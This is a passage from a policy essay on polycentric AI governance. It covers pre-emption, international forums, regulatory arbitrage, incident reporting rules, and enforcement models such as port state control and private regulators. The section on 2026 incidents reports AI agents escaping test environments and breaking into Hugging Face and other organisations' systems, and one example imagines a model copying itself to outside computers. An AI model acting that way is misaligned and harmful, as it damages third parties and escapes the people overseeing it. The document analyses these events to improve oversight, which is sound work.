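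The protection lost to federal pre-emption also depends on what states would otherwise do. CSIS notes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Replacing several near-identical state laws with an equally strong federal one would remove little protection today. The greater loss would be the states' freedom to respond later. If the recent pace continued, AI time horizons (the length of tasks AI can complete) would grow about a thousandfold during a three-year ban on state laws.

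These points favour a federal law that sets a minimum and displaces state laws only where the two conflict. The Institute for Law & AI took a compatible view of the June draft, calling it the best attempt so far but opposing its passage as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### Four forums between countries

No international body can override national AI laws as Congress can override state ones, so governments and companies choose which forums to take seriously. In 2024, the UN found that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives it examined, and that at least a hundred countries had joined none (Chesterman 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*). The table compares four forums relevant to human oversight.

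| Forum | Who takes part | Who stays out | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | All UN members may join the dialogue | The United States voted against appointing the panel | Nothing |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Nothing |
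| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization | Any sovereign state may join; no official list of members as of June 2026 | Unclear without a list | Nothing as of June 2026 |
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | More than 120 parties to the treaty, including the United States, China and Russia | Countries outside the treaty | The existing laws of war, but no specific limit on autonomy |

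The UN's scientific panel met for the first time in July 2026. It can give governments a shared account of the evidence, which would help them judge one another's rules, but it cannot require developers to do anything.

Signatories of the Paris Call, launched on November 9, 2026, promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier but did not sign the Paris Call, while OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Companies can therefore choose which agreements to join, and a company that signs only one can still present itself as committed to safety.

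China announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. Guey and colleagues compare its design with 14 other AI institutions and instruments. They score each on an index that adds points for emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness and subtracts points for emphasis on rights and safety. China's proposal scores +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. The proposal also opens membership to any state, with no test of shared values. They find no established multilateral body with the same focus on development that admits members on these terms.

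Their index describes what founders emphasise, not how strictly anyone will oversee AI, and the Chinese plan also lists safety and controllability among its principles. The proposed organisation scores 1 on a separate five-point scale for features such as a charter, a budget and voting rules. Guey and colleagues regard the organisation as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new body to challenge the existing ones. It might offer poorer countries access to technology that Western clubs do not. It could also give governments that dislike oversight duties a respectable place to cooperate without them, though its rules are too incomplete to show whether it will.

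The weapons talks include the countries that matter most, but the CCW works by consensus, so any of them can block a result. A group of government experts has met since 2017. Chesterman describes its progress as "halting, at best", held up by disputes over what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and what "meaningful human control" requires. Governments more capable of using such weapons have also tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The group was due to report to the treaty's November 2026 review conference on what a future agreement might contain.

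Supporters of a ban have already opened a second forum. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 166 to 3, with Russia among those against, for a resolution that set up additional consultations in New York. Such votes show broad support but are not binding. Cihon and colleagues note that frustrated campaigners have threatened to negotiate a treaty among willing states, as happened with landmines. That could help to stigmatise weapons without human control. But landmines were marginal for the strongest armies, which expect autonomy to be central to future wars, so a treaty that their governments did not join would leave most of the competitive pressure in place.

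### What companies have threatened and what they have done

Companies can also choose their forum by moving to another jurisdiction. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* warns that AI developers may move to places with weaker safety rules, but it names no company that has done so.

Examples of AI companies threatening to leave a jurisdiction over its rules are easier to find than examples of companies leaving. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but days later he said that it had no plans to leave. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047, a strict California safety bill, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the warning was never tested.

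Companies have withheld products more often than they have moved. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, and its immediate dispute was over privacy law. A month earlier, Apple had said it would hold back its AI features in the EU because of a digital competition law, but it introduced them there in 2025. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in March 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator. The market was worth enough for OpenAI to accept a higher standard, and it restored the service about four weeks later with more information for users and a way to object to the use of their data.

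An Illinois law concerns human oversight more directly. Since August 2025 it has barred AI from providing therapy without a licensed professional. The makers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, responded by blocking users in Illinois and urging them to complain to their legislators. Withholding a product can therefore also be a form of lobbying. Blocking users does not show that the rule is wrong, since the law was meant to keep unsupervised AI therapy out of Illinois.

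Uber's self-driving car tests are the clearest case of a company moving to escape oversight. In December 2016 Uber began testing the cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. When the state revoked the cars' registrations, Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them. Uber later reduced the number of people supervising each car from two to one. In March 2018 one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe. The car's supervisor had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of its supervisors and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

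Uber could move because it was testing a product rather than selling one to Californians, and it could test wherever the rules allowed. AI developers can also move their internal research, so a rule on human oversight of that research may be easier to escape than a rule on sales. But moving a whole laboratory would cost much more than moving a few cars, and no leading developer is known to have moved its laboratory because of an AI safety law.

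### Rival blocs instead of a regime complex

The idea of a regime complex assumes that its members face a common problem. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, argues that this holds for commercial AI but not for strategic AI, which states build for military and intelligence purposes. For commercial AI, standards bodies, regulators and companies overlap and share some commitment to transparency and limiting harm. Strategic AI belongs to opposed security blocs, such as NATO and China's military programmes. In Max's view it "escapes regime complexity altogether", because the blocs lack the shared norms, openness and means of verification that a regime needs.

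The law supports part of this argument. The EU's AI Act exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. Overlapping civilian rules therefore provide little help where the pressure to remove people from decisions may be greatest. The weapons talks have also failed to produce a binding limit in twelve years.

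Max's prediction that cooperation on commercial AI can continue alongside strategic rivalry rests on weaker evidence. It draws on 2020 research about the EU and Russia, which had kept trading energy despite a moderate conflict over Ukraine. When the conflict became severe with Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the EU sharply cut its imports of Russian gas, and it has since decided to end them.

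Rival blocs have agreed on common rules before. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits and inspections for nuclear missiles while each regarded the other as its main enemy. This is evidence that rivalry does not rule out a similar agreement on AI, though it does not make one likely, because the nuclear agreements took decades and covered objects that inspectors could count.

Chesterman places more weight on companies. A few firms decide what frontier AI to build, how fast and with what safeguards. States can still constrain them; American export controls on advanced chips, for example, constrain developers abroad. These firms also make it difficult to separate the two kinds of AI. The US Department of Defense used a general-purpose model from Anthropic, a commercial supplier, and objected to the company's terms.

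Max recognises that governments contest the boundary by declaring commercial technology a matter of national security. This can be another kind of forum shopping. If a government transfers an AI system from a civilian agency to a classified programme, regulators, outside evaluators and foreign partners may all lose sight of it at once, even though neither the system nor its developer has relocated.

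## Harms that fall between authorities

Regulators can lose oversight of an AI system when a government moves it into a classified programme. Some harms also escape regulators because several bodies would have to act together, and each has authority over only part of the problem. These bodies have a coordination gap when they lack agreed roles and plans for acting together.

Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the leading AI developers' policies concentrate on prevention, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and withholding a release until safeguards are ready. They contain little about what developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments should do together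 if prevention fails. If safeguards stopped 99 per cent of 500 serious failures, five would still get through.

One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself to outside computers but fails to make itself more capable. Its developer would understand it best, a cloud company might control the machines it ran on, and a government might have to order those machines shut down. In a crisis, the three would be discussing the problem for the first time, and none would know how the others planned to respond.

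### Why nobody prepares enough

A cloud company that keeps a team ready to shut down a runaway model pays the whole cost, while the benefit goes to everyone the model might have harmed. The company therefore has an incentive to spend too little, just as a lender does when it bears only part of the loss from its errors.

Mengesha adds that companies gain from staying vague, because publishing exactly what they would do in a crisis leaves them less room to bargain with regulators and respond to rivals. Warning signs are also hard to define. False alarms make people stop believing the warnings and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed signs let harm build up unnoticed.

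Other dangerous fields settle some of these matters in advance. The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains a common scale for nuclear incidents, so officials in different countries can quickly understand how serious an incident is. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. In the United States, each critical sector, such as energy, has a designated federal agency that brings together its owners and operators.

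These arrangements do not guarantee a good response. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4 on the seven-point nuclear scale and took a month to raise it to 7. Mengesha acknowledges that many countries lack the capacity to carry out the health regulations. The nuclear scale was created after Chernobyl, and the current health regulations came after the SARS outbreak of 2003. Mengesha wants similar arrangements for AI in place before a disaster, because the harm could be severe and there could be little time to respond.

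### A registry of response plans

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans, test them in exercises and look for gaps. The scenarios could be public while the plans remained confidential.

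For example, a developer's plan for an escaped model might depend on a cloud company shutting down certain machines within an hour, while the cloud company's plan requires a court order first. Each plan might look sensible by itself, and someone would have to compare them to notice the conflict.

Companies could make the promises credible by posting bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Good plans could also help them win public contracts or gain access to public computing power. But penalties would give companies a reason to file vague triggers, and someone would have to decide during a crisis whether a trigger had been met.

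Mengesha lists several other ways the registry could fail. The panel might choose scenarios too narrow to cover new dangers or too broad to prepare for. Companies might file impressive plans they could not or would not carry out, and officials might mistake a full set of filings for real preparation. Companies or agencies could also influence the choice of scenarios to suit themselves. Regular exercises would expose some of these problems, because a company that promised a team would have to produce one.

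The registry could start with a few scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Mengesha expects a global agreement to come too late, if at all, and recommends starting within countries, between pairs of allies or in single sectors, with procedures compatible enough to be combined later.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Mengesha also relies on laboratory games about climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had groups of ten players contribute towards a common target, with everyone losing money if the group fell short. In one version, players knew that the target was 150 units. In another, they knew only that it was between 100 and 200. Cooperation was almost assured when players knew the target, even if they did not know how much they would lose by missing it, but it collapsed when they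 knew only the range.

In a simplified case, ten companies must together spend $150 million on safeguards to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them $30 million. If they split the bill equally, a company that withholds its share saves $15 million but causes a disaster that costs it $30 million, so it pays.

Now suppose the sum required could be anything from $100 million to $200 million, with every amount equally likely. If the companies have agreed to spend the full $200 million, each $1 million that a company withholds raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This adds $300,000 to that company's expected losses and $3 million to the expected losses of all ten combined. Each company therefore keeps its money and loses $30 million in the disaster, although $20 million from each would have prevented it.

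With these figures, full cooperation can last only if the range of uncertainty is no wider than $30 million. Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether such a dividing line exists in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and found that players' behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty close to it. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know the odds, and that early signals of willingness to contribute helped.

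AI developers do not know the odds either. Mengesha attributes the collapse of cooperation to doubt about what others will do, but in the calculation a company would withhold its money even if it knew exactly what the other nine would pay. The registry would reduce doubt about other companies' plans but would not show where the danger point is, so it would probably do more to organise the response to a visible emergency than to make companies hold back beforehand.

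### AI agents that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and entered the systems of other organisations. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also includes the RubyGems incident, which The Brussels Times reported in *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

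| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| April | Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July | Anthropic did not know until July |
| May 12 | RubyGems, a site that distributes software, suspends new registrations for four days and later removes more than 500 malicious files | OpenAI publicly confirmed its agents' involvement in September |
| Late May | OpenAI's agents use the internet without permission | One internal team, but not the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
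| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident, then makes repairs and resumes tests | Those leaders did not understand the wider problem |
| July 10–13 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public learns that an AI agent was responsible, but not whose |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI investigates an alert and connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |
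| July 23–30 | Anthropic reviews its own tests, finds three incidents and publishes an account | Anthropic notifies its testing partner and contacts the affected organisations |

Hugging Face had to contain the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company tried to use leading AI models to help analyse the intrusion, but their safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then turned to another model, GLM. OpenAI (2026) later added Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders wider access to its models. A plan agreed in advance could have provided this access on the first day.

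But a registry would not have prevented the delay inside OpenAI. Its staff had seen warning signs about eight weeks before the company understood what its agents were doing, and a response plan cannot start until somebody recognises the trigger. OpenAI has since tightened its rules on reporting such signs. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes.

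Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions, so they might never have learned of them without the review. The fourth incident, from January, became known in August. In July KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cautioned that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no such incidents. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

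The companies disclosed a good deal, including OpenAI's technical report and a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, but they largely chose what to publish and when. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes governments as demanding changes to that arrangement.

### What the companies had to report

California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that the laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers cases where a model, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

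Arnold and Llerena think it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack met all the conditions of the fourth category. According to Mission Local, an official from California's emergency office told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena's objection to this kind of rule is convincing. Officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but the law requires a report only if those things are already true.

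KQED reported that OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities anyway. OpenAI has also asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, but it does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack qualified but that future incidents may not. Hennis (2026) writes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, published on a training company's website, that OpenAI filed a report on the attack. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it had received no formal report of the earlier RubyGems incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de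 sécurité*).

### Whether the AI Act reaches a test that goes wrong

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and the incidents occurred during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises Euronews's report on the dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the Act clearly does not apply to testing and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. He thinks it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company had put into service.

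A Commission official replied that the AI Office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU. But the Commission also told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce serious risks apply to a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its main training run.

If the duties apply during training and the AI Office enforces them, it can require safer tests before anything goes wrong. If it can act only after an escape affects Europe, a developer can test recklessly without facing action until that happens. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing systems on the market, so its application to unreleased models is uncertain.

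By October, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The same month, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny.

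Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of yearly sales, but it has not found that either company broke the law. By December 6, nearly 20 weeks had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. At METR's estimated pace, the length of tasks that AI can complete would have more than doubled in that time.

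### Delegation that nobody adds up

The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear could result from many small decisions that are each lawful and reasonable. Unlike an intrusion, it would therefore have no date, no victim and no company that can investigate it.

Suppose a benefits office lets AI refuse claims because people can appeal to a tribunal. The tribunal lets AI reject weak appeals because a legal-aid charity helps people with strong ones. The charity lets AI choose its clients because it assumes the benefits office has already corrected obvious mistakes. Each organisation relies on another to catch its errors, so a claimant with a good case may never reach anyone with the authority and time to change the result.

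The regulators of these three bodies could each conclude that nothing was wrong. Somebody would notice the problem only by following claimants from one organisation to the next, or by measuring how many important decisions people can still change across all three.

No public body appears to be responsible for measuring how much decision-making authority is delegated to AI. Official statisticians, including those at Eurostat and the US Census Bureau, ask businesses whether they use AI, but the answers do not show who can overrule it. US federal agencies publish lists of their AI uses, in which a system that makes ten decisions a year counts the same as one that makes a million. Anthropic publishes estimates of how often people delegate whole tasks to Claude, but these cover only its own product.

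Developers send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Those summaries cover a few companies and one kind of harm. The UN's scientific panel has a broader remit, but it assesses existing research, and nobody is collecting the figures it would need.

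Mengesha's proposal to base some triggers on outside measures of AI's effects on society comes closest to filling this gap. Useful measures might include how long people spend on each review, how often the review changes the outcome, and whether an organisation could still do the work without its AI. He and his colleagues could track human review at a software company because the company recorded it. Other organisations may not keep such records, or may not want to share them.

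Even good figures would not show how much delegation is too much. As in the games with an uncertain target, each organisation could reason that delegating a little more would hardly change the risk but would bring certain savings.

### Whether the gaps will fill themselves

Advocates of polycentric governance can reply that institutions often organise themselves to fill gaps without anyone designing the whole system. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues recommended monitoring AI governance to see whether it was organising itself or proving insufficient.

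Scattered arrangements can grow into a fairly coherent system, as they did in trade. In 1947, 23 countries signed a provisional agreement on tariffs, expecting a permanent trade organisation to follow. The US Congress never approved that organisation, so governments expanded the provisional agreement through successive rounds of talks until the World Trade Organization opened in 1995, 47 years after the signing. That system now has a gap again, because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear new appeals since December 2019. Some members have set up a substitute among themselves.

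Trade negotiators could move slowly because a country could usually lower a harmful tariff later. There may be much less time to act on AI. In September, Amodei warned that more capable agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. That is one executive's fear and not an established forecast, but even if the period were ten times longer, it would be at most ten years.

Governments can move much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by the end of September countries had adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The response to the escaped agents was also quick in some respects. Within three months of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic had searched its records, OpenAI had changed its rules, and the leading American developers had promised in the White House Accord to keep their models from hacking into other systems.

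It is therefore reasonable to hope that self-organisation will address sudden harms that people can see and survive. It is much less promising for cumulative delegation, which may never produce a single event that forces governments to meet. The monitoring that Cihon and colleagues recommended could show whether institutions were responding to cumulative delegation, but someone would first have to measure how much delegation there was.

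## Conditions for holding a common minimum of oversight

Measuring delegation would show when oversight was falling, but someone would still have to make further reductions unprofitable. A common minimum is a level of oversight that no governance centre may go below, though each may go above it. Some polycentric systems have kept such a minimum for decades despite competition from rivals with weaker rules. Others failed, such as the American bank supervisors that competed for fees before 2008. Whether a minimum holds depends largely on who can penalise a breach and whether they can detect one.

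### How partial penalties add up

The lender in the earlier example keeps human review only if it bears more than 25 per cent of the loss from its errors. Several bodies can impose that share between them. Suppose courts make the lender bear 15 per cent through damages, insurers 8 per cent through higher premiums, and regulators 7 per cent through fines. The total is 30 per cent, so the lender keeps review. If any one of the three stops, the lender's share falls to 23 per cent or less and it drops review. If four bodies each imposed 10 per cent instead, any one could stop and the lender would still bear 30 per cent and keep review.

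Suppose also that each centre has a one in ten chance of lapsing in a given year, perhaps because a government changes or a budget runs out, and that the lapses are independent.

| Who imposes the penalty | Lender's share of the loss | Share after one centre lapses | Chance that review lasts the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One centre at 30% | 30% | 0% | 90% |
| Courts 15%, insurers 8%, fines 7% | 30% | 15% to 23% | 73% |
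| Four centres at 10% each | 40% | 30% | 95% |

Three centres are therefore less dependable than one that imposes the whole penalty, if all three are needed to make the lender keep review. Having many centres makes review safer only if their combined penalties are larger than needed.

Even then, the extra penalty helps little if the centres lapse together. Insurers charge more partly because courts award damages, so if courts became more lenient, premiums would probably fall too. Competition from faster rivals also raises the share the lender has to bear, to about 44 per cent in the earlier example. Four centres at 10 per cent each are then not enough, and six would be needed to allow for the loss of one.

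### Local and global penalties in a model

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compares many local institutions with a single global one. It models climate agreements as a game in which 100 players form groups of four. Each player can give up a tenth of an endowment to help prevent a disaster. If fewer than three of the four contribute, everyone in the group risks losing whatever they have left.

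Some contributors, called punishers, also pay a tax to fund an institution that fines players who don't contribute. A local institution needs one punisher in a group of four and fines only members of that group. The global institution needs 25 punishers among the 100 players and can fine anyone. Players tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally try a strategy at random.

When a failing group had a 20 per cent risk of disaster, 56.6 per cent of groups reached their target under local institutions and 0.05 per cent did under the global institution. At a 50 per cent risk, 97.6 per cent succeeded under local institutions and 95.3 per cent under the global institution.

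The global institution did badly at low risk because it lost support after it succeeded. Once it had enough support, its fines soon drove out free-riding. Players who contributed but skipped the tax then did better than the punishers, support fell below 25, and free-riders returned. Players under local institutions had the same incentive to skip the tax, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found that neither kind of institution was robust to free-riding. But some groups could keep their punishers while others lost theirs, so the fines did not stop everywhere at once. A safety agency can lose support in a similar way when years without an accident make its budget look wasteful.

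Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2015) again found that several sanctioning institutions are more efficient than one. Vasconcelos, Hannam and colleagues (2019) reached a compatible conclusion about coalitions in *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods*. These papers share authors and a general approach, so they add less support than independent studies would.

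In the 2013 model, a group that fails harms only itself. That fits a lender that wrongly refuses local applicants, but not an AI agent that escapes and attacks computers elsewhere. If one group's failure harmed all ten groups, and each succeeded independently 56.6 per cent of the time, they would all avoid harm only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Even if each succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time, they would all avoid harm only 78 per cent of the time. When harm can spread, local enforcement needs a way to deal with the groups that fail.

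### Private regulators that compete for customers

Private companies could do some of the enforcement. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose that governments set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would oversee.

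Licensed regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they could not compete by being lenient, because any regulator that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. A government might then have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

Hadfield and Clark think licensing regulators could also work between countries that disagree about standards. In their example, seven regulators check whether facial recognition treats different groups of people fairly. One country licenses all seven. Another rejects the regulator that relies on panels of human judges, and a third rejects the three that examine only training data. A company picks a regulator licensed in every market it wants to enter. Each country keeps control of its own standard, and the company may need only one regulator.

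One obvious weakness of the proposal is that companies choose who regulates them. Hadfield and Clark cite two failures of private or delegated checking. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight, misjudged risky investments. Before the two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US aviation authority's supervision of the company's own checks was badly underfunded. Hadfield and Clark also warn that a market with only two or three AI companies could not support several competing regulators. Only five AI developers signed the White House Accord, so this is a serious problem for the most advanced models.

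American states have begun to build parts of such a market. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Illinois will test an audit requirement in practice, which New York gave up the chance to do when it dropped its own. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), most of the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement has a separate start date.

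California's legislature passed SB 813 in August. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes how the state would approve outside organisations to assess whether AI safeguards work as intended. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom has since signed SB 813, together with a bill that creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

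Whether a common minimum of oversight holds depends largely on whose licences each state accepts. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, by Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, suggests that states recognise each other's standards, as they do with driving licences. This would save companies money, but a verifier could then get approval from the most lenient state and work in all of them. Hadfield and Clark's version avoids this problem as long as each government decides for itself which verifiers to license. A federal scheme would also avoid it, because there would be only one licensing authority. Fathom (2026) also welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act for proposing a national market of verifiers.

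### Paying regulators to stay alert

A private regulator that inspects carefully has higher costs than one that approves everything. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models which government payments would make careful inspection worthwhile. In its main example, a strict regulator spends 1 unit more than a lax one and detects an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, while the lax one never does. Companies can see which kind of regulator they face, and in the cases that matter most they develop AI safely only under a strict one.

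One option, paying regulators a bounty of 1.2 for each unsafe company they catch, fails because strict regulators deter the conduct they are paid to find. Strict regulators earn no bounties and lose 1, while lax regulators break even, so regulators become lax and companies become unsafe.

The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call "vigilant incentives", is to pay every regulator 1.2 and take the money back from any that misses an unsafe company.

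| Payment scheme | Strict regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each catch | −1 | 0 |
| Regular payment, withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

Strict regulators now get a slightly higher payoff than lax ones, and in the simulations many regulators, though not all, became strict. If companies get so used to behaving safely that they would do so under any regulator, a lax regulator still gets the full payoff of 1.2, while a strict one still gets only 0.2. Regulators then become lax, and some companies eventually become unsafe again.

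The scheme depends on the government noticing what a regulator has missed, and Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. If it instead notices with probability *q*, a lax regulator expects to keep 1.2 × (1 − *q*), so a regulator gains from being strict only if *q* is more than about 83 per cent. Doubling the payment to 2.4 would lower this threshold to about 42 per cent. A government can make up for weak monitoring by paying more, but it still needs to find a good share of the misses itself, or it will be paying lax regulators for looking strict.

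Bova and colleagues also modelled a government that regulates companies directly and detects unsafe conduct as well as private regulators do. It deterred all the unsafe conduct that society would want to stop, but it also slowed companies down where the risk was too low to justify it. Private regulators mostly gave up in those cases, which made them the better choice overall. This advantage shrinks as the potential harm to outsiders grows, because excessive caution then matters less. The model leaves out bribery and other forms of capture. It also assumes that strict regulators affect all companies equally, which would not be true if countries set different requirements.

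### Ships under flags of convenience

Shipping has long maintained minimum safety standards despite competition from countries that enforce them laxly. The country where a ship is registered is mainly responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Owners can register their ships almost anywhere, and countries such as Panama and Liberia earn fees by attracting them. In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, agreeing to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in their ports, a system known as port state control. Other regions later made similar agreements.

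Inspectors check certificates, lifeboats, fire pumps, engines and the crew's living conditions. They can detain a ship until its owner repairs it, and they can ban a ship they have detained repeatedly. They don't need the consent of the country where the ship is registered, and they give no better treatment to ships from countries that have not ratified the safety conventions. An owner can avoid inspection only by keeping the ship out of the region's ports, which usually means giving up the trade there.

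The authorities also share their results and publish white, grey and black lists of flags. Ships with a poor record or a poorly rated flag face more frequent inspections. Delays are expensive, which gives owners a reason to choose a better registry and registries a reason to turn bad ships away. Liberia itself has been on the white list for years.

In 2000, about 9.5 per cent of ship inspections under the Paris agreement ended in detention. The rate fell to a little over 3 per cent by 2010 and has since risen to around 4 per cent. These figures partly reflect which ships the authorities chose to inspect. A 2008 study by Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff followed individual ships and found that an inspection reduced the number of faults at the next one by 63 per cent. The system is weakest against ships that don't need the ports. Since 2022, a "shadow fleet" of ageing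 tankers has carried Russian oil under obscure flags to buyers outside Europe, largely beyond the reach of European port inspectors.

A country can use access to its market to control AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) point out in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that the United States bars airlines that don't meet its safety standards, which influences standards worldwide. A government could likewise bar foreign lenders that don't let inspectors examine how people oversee their AI.

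Inspectors could test a stop control much as they ask a crew to lower a lifeboat. A reviewer's attention, like a crew's tiredness, is harder to check. Ships have to record hours of rest, but a 2020 World Maritime University study found that crews routinely adjusted these records to appear compliant. A bank could falsify its review logs just as easily. Inspectors would learn more from an unannounced drill with a few planted errors. This could work in a loan office that serves local customers, but a foreign developer can keep its internal research away from inspectors in any jurisdiction whose market it doesn't need.

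### Trade measures in the Montreal Protocol

Countries that refused to join the Montreal Protocol could have sold the chemicals its members were giving up, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and aerosols. Members therefore banned CFC imports from non-members from 1990 and CFC exports to them from 1993. They also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs. A non-member that followed the treaty's limits could be exempt.

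These measures made staying out more expensive as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves $50 million a year by staying out but loses $10 million in trade with each member. It stays out if there are four members and joins if there are six. A treaty like this can therefore grow quickly once enough large markets belong to it, but may never reach that point if too few join at the start.

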